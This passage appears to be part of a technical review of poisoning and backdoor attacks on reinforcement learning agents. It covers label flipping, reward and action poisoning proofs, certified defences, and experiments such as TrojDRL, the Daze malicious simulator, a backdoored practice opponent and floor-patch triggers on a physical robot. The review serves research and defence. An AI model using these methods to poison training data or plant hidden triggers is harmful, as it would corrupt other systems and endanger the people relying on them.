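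which does not contain q. A model with q = 0.8 and another with q = 0.3 therefore get exactly the same push from the flipped label.

The attacker can use this to teach the model a chosen policy. The attacker calculates the gradient of the clean loss at the desired weights, then looks for a set of label flips that cancels it. If the flips cancel the gradient exactly, training on the flipped labels leads to the desired weights from any starting point, because the loss has a single minimum.

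The attacker does not need to know the victim's current weights, but must know the features, the comparisons and the settings of the loss. In one test with 50 real comparisons, Yang and colleagues first chose seven labels to flip and set the resulting policy as the target. Their algorithms recovered exactly those seven flips. The test showed that the algorithms could find a solution known to exist, but it did not cover whether the flips would work on a model with different features.

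Training an ordinary language model usually changes its internal features too, and Yang and colleagues show that the shift caused by a flipped label then generally depends on the model's current parameters. The exact guarantee therefore no longer holds, although a flipped label still favours the wrong answer in any model.

### Does a shared dataset make poisons transfer?

The table compares what each poison takes from a trained network with the evidence that it works on other victims.

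| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the poison takes from a network | Test on a different algorithm or network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Observations, actions and rewards | Bad actions | Yes, with nine algorithms |
| Wang and colleagues | Observations, actions and rewards | Bad actions | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Rewards | Nothing from the victim | Yes, with several algorithms |
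| Coverage attack, raw data | Observations and actions | Nothing | Worked on four algorithms without a surrogate |
| Coverage attack, features | Observations and actions | Features | One algorithm in one task |
| Qiu and colleagues | Recorded data | Value errors and gradients | Not shown |
| World-model attack | Recorded next states | Gradients | Preliminary, with one surrogate |
| Yang and colleagues | Preference labels | Fixed features | No |

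The attacks with the best evidence of working on several algorithms use little or no information from a neural network. The evidence is much weaker for poisons that depend on a network's gradients. All the victims train on the same poisoned dataset, but these experiments don't show that gradient-based poisons work reliably on all of them.

These experiments therefore can't show whether self-gathered data caused the Atari failure. Such poisons often transfer between image classifiers, which have both fixed data and fixed labels. Offline Q-learning has fixed data but changing targets, so testing it could help show whether transfer depends on the fixed data or the fixed labels.

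A researcher could record an Atari agent's play, compute a pixel poison using one offline learner, and train other learners on the poisoned recording from new starting weights. If the poison worked on the new learners, changing targets alone would not prevent transfer. The Atari failure would then more likely be due to agents gathering their own data or to PPO using each batch only briefly. Limiting how long each learner can use a record would help distinguish these two causes. If the poison worked on the original learner but failed on the others, the Atari failure could be explained without agents gathering their own data.

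## Proofs about attackers who do not know the learner

Poisons made without using a neural network also have the strongest theoretical support. As with the false rewards in the five-square game, any learner that finds good policies will move towards the policy that is best under the altered rewards. In online learning, the attacker has to keep changing rewards for as long as the learner plays, so the theory also has to cover how much the attacker changes them in total.

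### Two actions and one false reward

Researchers often judge an online learner by its regret, the total reward it misses by not following the best policy from the start. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. For small tasks, several algorithms have proven regret bounds that grow roughly as √T.

Suppose a learner chooses T times between two actions that earn 1.0 and 0.6. The attacker wants it to choose the second, so it lowers the first action's reward from 1.0 to 0.5 whenever the learner chooses that action. Each such choice adds 0.1 to the learner's regret, measured on the altered rewards. If that regret is at most √T, the learner chooses the first action at most √T/0.1 = 10√T times, and the attacker lowers the rewards by at most 5√T in total.

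| Steps | Most times the learner can choose the first action | Share of all steps | Most the attacker can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 5,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 50,000 |

The calculation uses the learner's regret but not its parameters or algorithm. The attacker needs no gradients, so the angle between two models' gradients, which limits transfer in the first-order theory, doesn't matter.

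The total change an attacker must make depends on which reward it changes. Raising the second reward by 0.5 would also put the second action ahead by 0.1, but the attacker would then have to change the reward on almost every step, for a total of about 495,000 over a million steps. Lowering the first reward by too little can also make the total large. If the attacker lowers it by only 0.41, the second action is ahead by 0.01, and the learner can choose the first action up to 100√T times before its regret reaches √T. The total change could then be as much as 41√T.

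### Unknown learners in an unknown task

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to tasks with many states. An attacker who knows the task does not change the rewards of the target policy's actions. The attacker lowers the reward of any other action by that action's advantage over the target policy, plus a margin that is larger in states the learner seldom visits. In the two-action example, the advantage is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the margin is 0.1.

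An attacker who doesn't know the task can't calculate these advantages. Rakhsha and colleagues' attack, U2, finds them out by experimenting on some of its victims. It assumes that L learners take turns in the same task, each for T steps, as when many copies of a virtual assistant learn separately from their users. The attacker sees every state, action and reward. It then

1. replaces all the rewards of the first few learners with coin flips, worth 0 or 1;
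2. uses what these learners do to estimate the task's rewards and transition probabilities, with margins of error;
3. stops when the estimates are good enough for the attack to cost at most m more per step than it would with full knowledge;
4. lowers the rewards of the remaining learners by enough to work in every task that fits the estimates.

Rewards decided by coin flips make learners explore because no action is better than any other. A learner that rarely tried an action could not tell whether that action was slightly better or slightly worse than the rest, so it would sometimes choose the wrong policy in a task where the difference was real. An algorithm with a guarantee against such mistakes therefore has to keep trying every action.

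The proof requires that the learners be efficient and that every policy have a nonzero probability of visiting every state. The number of learners the attacker uses for exploration grows only with log L, where L is the total number of learners. Going from a thousand learners to a million roughly doubles the number used for exploration, so their share of the total falls about 500-fold. The remaining cost per step shrinks as T grows.

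The constants are much less favourable. In the five-square game with a random starting square, γ = 0.9, 1,000 learners and m = 0.1, Rakhsha and colleagues' stopping rule requires at least 1.5 billion observations of every move from every square, if the noise parameter in their formula is 1 and the attacker accepts a 5% risk of wrong estimates. Even with m = 1, as large as the only reward in the game, it requires 15 million. The theorem shows that an attacker can succeed without knowing the task or the learner, but it doesn't make U2 a practical attack.

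### Changing actions instead of rewards

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) studies an attacker who knows neither the task nor the learning algorithm. The attacker can only replace the learner's action with another before it reaches the environment.

Such an attacker can make an action look bad only by replacing it with a worse one. In the two-action example it could achieve nothing, because 0.6 is already the lowest reward. If a third action earned 0.2, the attacker could substitute it whenever the learner chose the first, making the first seem to earn 0.2. Liu and Lai therefore assume that in every state at least one action is worse than following the target policy.

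In their attack, LCB-H (LCB stands for "lower confidence bound"), the attacker has to find out which action that is. If the learner chooses the target action, the attacker does not change it. Otherwise, the attacker carries out the target action with probability 1 − 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With probability 1/H, it carries out the action with the lowest plausible value given the data so far. An action that has rarely been tried has a wide range of plausible values, so the attacker keeps trying it until there is enough data to rule it out.

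The attacker mostly substitutes the target action because it needs to know how well the target policy does after each possible mistake. It estimates this from stretches of play in which the environment received only target actions, giving more weight to stretches in which it had to replace the learner's actions. With the attack's substitution probabilities, no weight exceeds e, about 2.7, so a few unusual episodes can't distort the estimate much.

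With probability at least 1 − 4p, the number of actions the attacker changes is at most

H(R + 2H²√(R log(1/p)))/Δ + 307SAH⁴ log(2SAT/p)/Δ².

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Δ is the smallest amount by which the worst action falls short of the target policy. R is a bound on the learner's regret, measured against the best policy in each episode separately. Liu and Lai need this standard, which is stricter than ordinary regret, because the attacker changes which bad action it chooses, and this makes the task seem to change. The first term accounts for the learner's remaining attempts at other actions, and the second accounts for finding the worst ones.

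This bound is also very loose. Liu and Lai simulated a task with ten states, five actions and ten-step episodes, in which average rewards ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so Δ was at most 0.6. The bound's second term alone therefore exceeds 11 billion, more than the 10 billion steps in the simulation. In the simulation, the amount of manipulation grew only logarithmically with time against three different learners, and LCB-H nearly matched an attacker who knew the task.

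### Targets that an attacker cannot reach

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attacks are impossible when altered rewards, like the true ones, must stay between 0 and 1. Its attacker, like those above, changes nothing when the learner takes a target action, because the total amount of change would otherwise grow in proportion to T.

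A task with two steps and two actions, A and B, shows the difficulty. The target policy is to choose A everywhere. Choosing A at the start earns 0.1 and leads to a room where A earns another 0.1, for a total of 0.2. Choosing B at the start leads to a different room, where A earns 1.0.

An attacker who changes only rewards can lower the reward for choosing B at the start to 0, but a learner that chooses B and then A still earns 1.0. An attacker who changes only actions can carry out A when the learner chooses B, but both choices then lead to the same result, so the learner has no reason to prefer A. An attacker who can change both carries out A when the learner chooses B and reports a reward of 0. Choosing B and then A then earns 0 + 0.1 = 0.1, less than the 0.2 for choosing A twice.

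Rangi and colleagues prove that this combined attack works on any learner with regret of about √T, even if the attacker knows nothing about the task. The number of changed actions and the total change in reward both grow as √T. An attack whose changes grow more slowly cannot work on every such learner, because one algorithm, BARBAR-RL, has regret of at most about √T + C² when the attacker's total changes are C. If C grows more slowly than √T, then C² grows more slowly than T, and BARBAR-RL still settles on the truly best policy.

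Changing rewards alone is enough if the altered rewards can take any value. In the example, a reward of −1 for B at the start would bring the total reward for taking B and then A down to 0. U2 also relies on unlimited changes to rewards, so Rangi and colleagues' impossibility result does not contradict it.

### Which linear tasks an attacker can poison

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, April 2026) gave an exact test for a broader class of tasks, linear Markov decision processes. In these tasks, d numbers called features describe each pair of state and action. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the transition probabilities are also linear in them. Different actions may share features, so the attacker cannot always change one reward without changing others.

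The test looks for false reward weights that put the target policy ahead by the largest possible margin, g, in every state that policy visits. The false weights must leave the rewards for target actions in those states unchanged and must not be too large. This is a convex optimization problem, which standard software can solve. If g is positive, an attacker who knows the task can teach the target policy to any no-regret learner, and the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than T. Otherwise, no such attack exists.

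For instance, the actions in the two-action example could share one feature, with a value of 1.0 for the first action and 0.6 for the second, and a true weight of 1. To keep the second reward at 0.6, the attacker must keep the weight at 1, which leaves the first reward at 1.0. The best margin is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so the attack is impossible. If each action has its own feature, with weights of 1.0 and 0.6, the attacker can lower the first weight to 0.5 and leave the second unchanged.

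"Impossible" here means that at least one ordinary learner resists the attack. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, which fits its value estimates to the features. The false reward of 0.5 would still mislead a learner that ignored the shared feature and kept a separate average for each action. The protection therefore depends on how the learner represents the task.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, Half-Cheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum, using features learned by a neural network. For each task they collected 100 learned versions that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. Attacks succeeded on 97% to 100% of the vulnerable versions and failed on 88% to 93% of the robust ones. But the features varied between runs, so the same task could be classed as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. They warn that the guarantee may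 not hold for the original task.

A separate theorem covers an attacker who doesn't know the task's rewards or dynamics. The attacker first uses false rewards to get the learner to follow the target policy, which produces the data needed to estimate that policy's value. It then penalizes other actions and makes only limited corrections to the rewards of target actions. If the first stage lasts about √T of the T episodes, the total attack cost grows no faster than T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million episodes, ignoring constant factors.

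This result has more conditions than the exact test. The attacker must know the features, the learner must be a particular type that plans with an optimistic model of the task, and both stages must pass checks. When a check fails, the algorithm returns "non-attackable", but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues point out that a different attack might still work.

The table compares the attacks that do not require knowledge of the task.

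| Attack | What the attacker changes | Learner | Other main conditions | Growth of the total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U2 | Rewards, by any amount | Efficient | L learners in one task, and every policy visits every state | T log L + L√T, if regret grows as √T |
| LCB-H | Actions | Low regret even in a changing task | Target policy never the worst choice | The learner's regret, or log T if that is larger |
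| Rangi and colleagues | Actions, and rewards between 0 and 1 | Regret of about √T | Target actions earn more than 0 | √T |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | Rewards | Optimistic and model-based | Linear task with known features, and both checks succeed | T^(3/4) |

### Guarantees for the defender

A learner can also have a guaranteed limit on the damage from false rewards. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) study a learner that repeatedly chooses among K actions with d features each, and an attacker who changes each reward after seeing the choice. If the changes total at most C and the learner knows C, its regret over T rounds is at most about √(dT log K) + dC.

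In the two-action example, with d = 2 and a million steps, an attack with a budget of C = 5,000 could cause a regret of about 11,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An ordinary learner misled by the same attack loses 0.4 on each of at least 990,000 steps, for a total of at least 396,000. No algorithm can remove the dependence on dC, so an attacker with a large enough budget can always do harm.

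Many such learners are vulnerable to changes in the rewards of actions they rarely choose. To estimate an action's value fairly, they divide each observed reward by the probability of choosing that action. If a learner chooses an action 1% of the time, changing its reward by 1 counts as a change of 100. An attacker can exploit this by changing rewards only when the learner chooses a rare action. The attacks above also change rewards at those times.

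For offline learning, certified defences bound the effect of any set of changes to the data, up to a given number of changed records. *COPA* describes one based on voting. The developer divides the recorded trajectories, one per episode, into groups and trains a separate policy on each group. In each state, the agent takes the action that most of these policies choose. A trajectory's group depends only on its own contents, so changing one trajectory can't move the others to different groups.

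Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one policy, and replacing a trajectory counts as two changes. K changes can therefore alter at most K votes, and each altered vote reduces the winning action's lead by at most 2. If 35 of 50 policies vote to brake and 15 vote to accelerate, the lead is 20, and no attacker can change the decision with nine changes. This holds whether the attacker used a surrogate, read every parameter or guessed, so the defender doesn't need to know whether poisons transfer.

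The number of policies limits the guarantee. Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies can withstand only about 24 changes, or 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories in the dataset for Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road. Each policy also learns from a small part of the data. With 50 policies, the average score in Freeway fell from 12.0 to 10.95. In Breakout it fell from 97.6 to 60.25, but scores there varied so much between runs that the size of the drop is uncertain.

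Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add random noise to the training updates, a technique from differential privacy that limits how much any one record can affect the result. For a given number of changed records, the method gives a number κ such that the agent's expected return is at least e^(−κ) times its clean value, apart from a small correction. With κ = 0.5, an agent with a clean return of 16 would keep at least about 9.7. Changing more records raises κ and lowers the guaranteed return.

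Liu and colleagues trained 50 noisy policies on 976 Freeway trajectories and combined their outputs by vote. At a moderate noise level, the agent's choice could withstand changes to 58.7 trajectories on average, about 6% of the dataset, but the average score fell 17%, from 20.1 to 16.6. More noise strengthens the certificate but lowers scores further, especially in Breakout, where the highest noise level cut a DQN agent's score from 385 to 268 and a C51 agent's from 389 to 103.

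They also report that their method guarantees at least half the clean return in Freeway when an attacker poisons 7.17% of the trajectories, against 0.008% for *COPA*. These percentages exaggerate the improvement because they must refer to datasets of different sizes. In a dataset of 976 trajectories, 7.17% is 70 trajectories, but 0.008% is less than a tenth of one. In the larger dataset that *COPA* used, 0.008% would be about ten trajectories, so the improvement in the number of trajectories is about sevenfold, not 900-fold. *COPA*'s guarantee also covers only a specific run of the game, whereas the new one covers the expected return.

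### Why the proofs say little about pixel poisons

Nobody has proved that PPO or DQN has low regret on Atari games. These agents often find good policies in practice, which is a reason to expect false rewards to work on them too. But an agent that explores too little may never discover that the attacker's action now earns the most reward. The bounds are also not useful at this scale, because LCB-H's bound grows in proportion to the number of states, and a game with 28,224 input values of 256 levels each has 256^28,224 possible inputs.

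Certified defences are closer to deep learning, since both teams tested theirs on neural networks that learned Atari games. But each certificate holds only up to a certain number of changed records, however small each change is. An attacker who alters every screen by 1/255 has changed the whole dataset, and no useful certificate covers that. The certificates also assume a fixed dataset, so they don't cover Foley and colleagues' watermark attack on Breakout, which poisoned only 5% of the data but targeted agents that learned online.

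The attack theorems also depend on changing which policy is best, and faint pixel changes usually don't do that. A better learner should be harder to mislead if the rewards are true and it can still tell the screens apart, but it follows the attacker's policy sooner if the rewards are false.

Regret depends only on what happens in situations the learner encounters. In some of Foley and colleagues' experiments, the target screen never appears during training, so an agent could take any action on it without adding to its regret. These theorems therefore don't show whether a pixel poison will transfer to another agent.

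## Experiments with reward changes and triggers that need no surrogate

Experiments show that false rewards and altered environments can also mislead deep learners such as PPO and DQN, which the attack theorems do not cover. In most of these experiments, the attacker could not read the victim's parameters and computed no gradients on a surrogate model, but could change the rewards or the environment, which is more powerful than making faint pixel changes.

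### Making an agent perform badly

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an attacker that knows which states and actions are possible but not the learning algorithm, the network or the environment's dynamics. The attacker sees each state, action and reward as the agent trains and can change the reward. It has too little memory and computing power to learn from past records, so it cannot train a surrogate.

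The attacker generates a random policy before training starts and can use it in two ways. In the action evasion attack, the attacker lowers the reward whenever the agent does roughly what the random policy would do. In a maze, some penalized moves will be the only way forward at a junction, so the agent never finds the exit. In an open space, where many routes lead to the exit, penalizing one direction does little harm. The action inducing attack works better there because it penalizes everything except the random policy's actions, which teaches the agent to wander.

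Both attacks change the reward only when the agent doesn't take the action the attacker wants. An agent that learns efficiently soon avoids these penalties, as in the proofs, so the attacker has little left to change. In MountainCar, a task where the agent must drive a car out of a valley, agents rarely took the penalized actions after the first few rounds of training.

Xu and colleagues attacked two variants of DQN on four simple control tasks, and PPO and three algorithms that reuse old data (DDPG, TD3 and SAC) on four simulated robots. They scored each agent by the best policy it had at any point in training, which is a strict standard for an attack. The table gives these scores for Hopper, the one-legged robot, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, TD3 scored 3,502 and SAC scored 3,496. The random attacker changed rewards at arbitrary moments.

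| Share of steps changed | TD3, random | TD3, evasion | TD3, inducing | SAC, random | SAC, evasion | SAC, inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 | 3,468 | 3,463 | 3,397 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 | 3,414 | 3,335 | 3,489 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 | 3,355 | 2,220 | 2,224 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 | 3,492 | 55 | 2,901 |

The random attacker did little harm, so the damage came from choosing which rewards to change. Reversing the sign of every reward until the 1% budget ran out also did little, leaving TD3 at 3,157. However, the action inducing attack did less damage at 2% than at 1%, and in LunarLander both attacks failed against one of the DQN variants.

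The changes were rare but large. Each one shifted a Hopper reward by 25, while the best policies earn only about 4 per step. Across the eight tasks, the change was between three and seven times the range of the average reward per step. A developer could probably spot such values by inspecting individual rewards, but might miss them by looking only at averages.

Xu and colleagues also compared action evasion, which needs no surrogate, with Sun and colleagues' black-box attack, which uses an imitator of the victim as its surrogate. Both attacks had the same limits and the same victim, a PPO agent controlling a simulated swimmer. The imitator-based attack lowered the average reward per episode during training from 30.1 to 25.5, while action evasion lowered it to 14.8 and ran 52 times faster. The comparison covers only one task and one algorithm, and Xu and colleagues designed action evasion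 themselves.

Knowledge of the task still helps the attacker. When the attacker penalized the actions of an expert policy instead of a random one, the swimmer's average fell to −2.2. To do this, an attacker would need a well-trained agent for the same task.

### Steering an agent to a chosen policy

In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) gave an attacker the same access but the harder goal of making the agent follow a policy of the attacker's choice. They published the work in a journal in 2025 as *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

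Their adaptive target attack replaces the reward r for action a with

r − Δ · d(a, a†),

where a† is the action the attacker wants in that state, Δ is the largest penalty and d is the distance between the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, d is 0 for the desired action and 1 for any other. If actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the penalty shrinks gradually as the agent gets closer to the desired action. This tells the agent which way to adjust.

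The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the true rewards. Suppose the attacker wants the agent in the five-square game always to move up. With a penalty of Δ = 0.5, moving down from S3 still earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent still moves down there. From S2, moving down twice is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.05, so the agent moves up instead. The attack therefore works in S1 and S2 but fails in S3, where the penalty would have to exceed 1.

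The table shows the average distance between the agent's actions and the desired ones over all of training. For Acrobot and CartPole, this is the share of steps on which the agent didn't take the desired action. A random target policy usually performs badly, while an expert one performs as well as any policy an efficient learner would find.

| Task and learner | Target policy | Distance, clean agent | Distance, attacked agent | Average change in reward per step |
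|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, DQN variant | Random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot, DQN variant | Expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole, DQN variant | Random | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| CartPole, DQN variant | Expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

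The attack brought every agent closer to its target, although the learners and tasks differ a great deal. Xu and Singh tested expert targets because an attacker may want a policy that scores well but behaves in a way the developer would not accept. These targets were harder to reach and sometimes required very large changes to the reward. In Walker2d, the attacker subtracted an average of 9 points per step, while the best policies earn only about 5. Such an attack needs nearly complete control of the reward signal.

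In MountainCar and HalfCheetah, Xu and Singh also stopped the attack once it had used up a fixed budget. When the budget was large enough, the agents stayed close to the target policy long after the attack stopped and drifted back slowly. By then they rarely tried other actions, so they collected little evidence that those actions had become rewarding again. A simpler attack that also raised the reward for desired actions had to change the reward at every step, so it ran out of budget early and the agents recovered sooner.

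False rewards also work on fixed datasets, as Xu and colleagues showed with the policy contrast attack.

### Changing what an action leads to

Li and colleagues combined false rewards with false next states. With probability δ, their attacker replaces the recorded next state with one drawn uniformly at random from those the same action could have produced. The victim therefore learns a mixture of the true transition probabilities and a uniform distribution over the possible next states.

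They tested this in a small maze. When the agent tries to move, it stays put 70% of the time. If every move has only these two outcomes and δ is 0.5, the victim learns that it stays put 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 60% of the time. Even with δ = 1, the attacker could lower this only to 50%. False outcomes alone therefore have a limited effect, so the attacker also needs false rewards.

Without the attack, the agent would have turned right at a key square. The attacker wanted it to go down instead, through squares with a penalty of 5 points. The attacker adjusted its reward changes as data came in, and over five runs the agent's average Q-value for moving down ended about 1 point above the alternatives, as intended. When the attacker put more weight on keeping outcomes realistic, it had to change the rewards more.

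This experiment provides the weakest evidence about deep reinforcement learning, because the victim used ordinary Q-learning and every round of training supplied a record for every action in every square. An Atari agent sees only a tiny part of its game, and nobody could list every screen that might follow another. Li and colleagues do not prove that their method converges and leave that to future work.

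### Why many networks can learn the same trigger

A backdoor trigger can work on different networks for the same reason that a false reward can. Suppose a red light comes on for a single move in some rounds of the five-square game, and the attacker gives 2 points for moving up while it is on. Moving up is then worth at least 2 points and moving down at most 1, so any learner that can tell whether the light is on will do better by moving up when it is. Two networks may store this rule in different weights, but the same rewards train both to follow it.

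The light must be easy to recognise, and the agent must see it often enough to connect it with the reward. Visibility alone is not enough: Foley and colleagues' watermark was also visible, but their attacker linked it to an action through pixel changes fitted to the victim's gradients, not through rewards.

Kiourti and colleagues demonstrated the reward-based method in 2019 with *TrojDRL*, one of the earliest poisoning attacks on deep reinforcement learning. Their attacker adds a coloured block to some of the agent's observations and changes the rewards to favour a chosen action. The attacker does not need to read the policy, but must be able to read and alter both the observations and the rewards.

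In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran TrojDRL against PPO agents in four Atari games. The trigger, a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen, appeared in 0.3% of training steps. When it appeared after training, the agents took the attacker's chosen action between 88.2% and 98.6% of the time.

### A simulator that never touches the rewards

Developers often train agents in simulators that other people wrote. Many robotics simulators receive an action and return the next state, while the developer's own code calculates the reward. A malicious simulator of this kind cannot read or change rewards, so TrojDRL would not work. Rathbun and colleagues designed the Daze attack for this situation. The attacker does not know the developer's task, algorithm or network, but controls what the agent observes and which action the simulator carries out.

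The attack relies on random actions being a bad strategy in almost any useful task. The simulator occasionally shows the trigger. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the game continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator briefly replaces its actions with random ones, so the agent's true rewards fall. Suppose an agent normally earns 1 point per step but only 0.2 with random actions. Eight random steps then reduce its total by 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 points, a loss the agent avoids by taking the chosen action.

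Rathbun and colleagues prove that if random actions are never part of an optimal policy, the optimal policy in the altered simulator always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears. This policy is also optimal in the original task when no trigger is present, so the backdoor need not make the agent perform worse there.

The table compares the two attacks on PPO agents, with results averaged over five training runs. The trigger appeared in 1% of steps in the three robot tasks and 0.3% of steps in the Atari games. Success means the agent took the attacker's chosen action or, for the robots, one very close to it. The returns are from episodes without the trigger.

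| Task | Success, Daze | Success, TrojDRL | Return with Daze | Return of clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Q*bert | 99.3% | 88.2% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 95.7% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 98.6% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 98.5% | 466 | 477 |

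Daze roughly matched or beat TrojDRL in every task, and its victims performed about as well as clean agents. Daze's large lead in the robot tasks calls for some caution, because TrojDRL was designed for small sets of discrete actions and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt it to continuous ones. The trigger in these tasks was also artificial, an extra number added to the agent's input. The Atari results are better evidence that an agent can pick out a trigger in an ordinary image.

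Two further agents learned from simulated depth-camera images and then controlled real robots. The first had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot, and the second had to deliver a ball to a table. In simulation, the trigger worked 92.3% and 93.2% of the time. On the real robots, it made the first agent drive into the other robot and the second turn sharply, crash and drop its ball. The real-robot runs were demonstrations, and all of the paper's success rates come from simulation.

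Defences that compare suspicious data with clean data are of little use to a developer with a malicious simulator, who has no clean data. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code a developer can inspect, though they warn that inspection can miss things.

### An opponent built to lose

The attacker in *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) has even less access. It publishes a trained agent that other developers use as a practice opponent. This opponent can only make legal moves in the game, and the victim receives true observations and rewards.

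The trigger is a short pause in which the opponent does nothing for four steps. If the victim responds with the moves the attacker wants, the opponent plays badly for a while, for example by avoiding the ball in Pong, and lets the victim score. Otherwise, the opponent goes back to playing normally. The victim learns to respond to the pause with those moves because doing so helps it score. Anyone who knows about the backdoor can later exploit it when playing against the victim.

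The attacker trains the losing behaviour in advance against ten practice agents that stand in for the victim. These agents are surrogates in a sense, but the attacker uses them only to learn how to lose quickly against any opponent, and they do not need to have the victim's parameters or policy.

*Fox in the Henhouse* (ICML 2026) reports that corrupting 3% of the data gave a peak success rate above 90% and cut returns by 80%. The full results vary much more than these figures suggest. In the table, a CNN is a network that sees only the ten most recent screens, while an LSTM also has a memory of earlier ones.

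| Game and network | Success, PPO | Success, DQN | PPO return, no triggers | PPO return, triggers in 10% of play | PPO return, triggers in 30% of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, CNN | 34.4% | 31.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong, LSTM | 48.0% | 39.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing, CNN | 35.0% | 33.8% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing, LSTM | 91.3% | 86.5% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround, CNN | 67.3% | 53.4% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
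| Surround, LSTM | 83.2% | 84.4% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

Returns fell by more than 80% only for networks with a memory, playing Boxing or Surround against an opponent that spent 30% of the game on trigger pauses. When these pauses took up 10% of play, the return of the Boxing agent with a memory fell by 18%. The same pauses did not hurt a clean Pong agent, whose return stayed between 18.9 and 19.4, so the losses came from what the poisoned agents had learned.

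The attack's success depended heavily on the victim's network but, in most cases, little on its learning algorithm. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network with a memory can more easily connect its response to a reward that arrives later. An attack can therefore work without knowledge of the victim and still be much more effective against some victims than others.

The backdoor may also have lowered scores in normal play. With 3% of its data corrupted, the Pong agent with a CNN scored 15.3 without triggers, compared with 18.9 for a clean agent. With 2% corrupted, it scored 18.8 and the trigger worked just as often, so some of the drop at 3% may be due to chance.

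Further training against normal opponents removed only part of the backdoor. In Surround, 128,000 extra steps lowered the trigger's success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%. But the malicious opponent has to track its score and switch between behaviours, which a plain neural network cannot do in its current form. The attacker therefore has to supply program code along with the network, which a developer could inspect.

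### Triggers on a physical robot

A trigger in a video game looks the same every time it appears on screen, but in a robot's camera image it changes with the light, distance and angle. The robot may also have sensors that the attacker cannot influence. Huang, Ye and colleagues (*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, 2026) measured how much these differences matter on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, which changed the camera image but not the LiDAR readings.

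Huang and colleagues trained PPO agents in simulation, poisoned 5% of the training steps and then tested the agents on the real robot. TrojDRL's trigger worked in 34.5% of trials, far less often than in the Atari games. Two later attacks, BadRL and SleeperNets, succeeded 57.0% and 21.3% of the time. Huang and colleagues' own attack succeeded 83.5% of the time, and the poisoned agent still completed 89.1% of its normal journeys, compared with 91.1% for a clean agent. When the agents were trained with TRPO, PPO's predecessor, the same attack succeeded 76.3% of the time.

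Their attack trains the victim to respond to a family of patches instead of one. A diffusion model, a network that creates images by gradually removing noise, generates varied patches, and the researchers also vary the patches' size and brightness during training. Success fell to 43.4% with a single fixed patch and to 56.7% without the variations in size and brightness. Random crops had a similar role in the image-classifier experiments.

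Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only add triggers to a small part of the training data, but their algorithm requires white-box access and partial control of training. It uses the victim's own advantage estimates to choose which steps to poison, trains the victim directly to produce the desired movement, and improves the patches by testing them on the victim's policy. The experiment shows that a trigger can still work after the move from simulation to a physical robot, but it doesn't show that an attacker without the victim's parameters could plant one this reliable.

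### A fair comparison with pixel poisons

The table shows what makes the desired behaviour attractive to the victim in each attack.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Why the victim learns the behaviour | Uses the victim's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues; Xu and Singh | Rewards | Other actions earn less | No |
| Li and colleagues | Rewards and recorded outcomes | Other actions seem to earn less | No |
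| TrojDRL | Observations and rewards | Obeying the trigger earns more | No |
| Rathbun and colleagues | The simulator | Ignoring the trigger leads to random actions | No |
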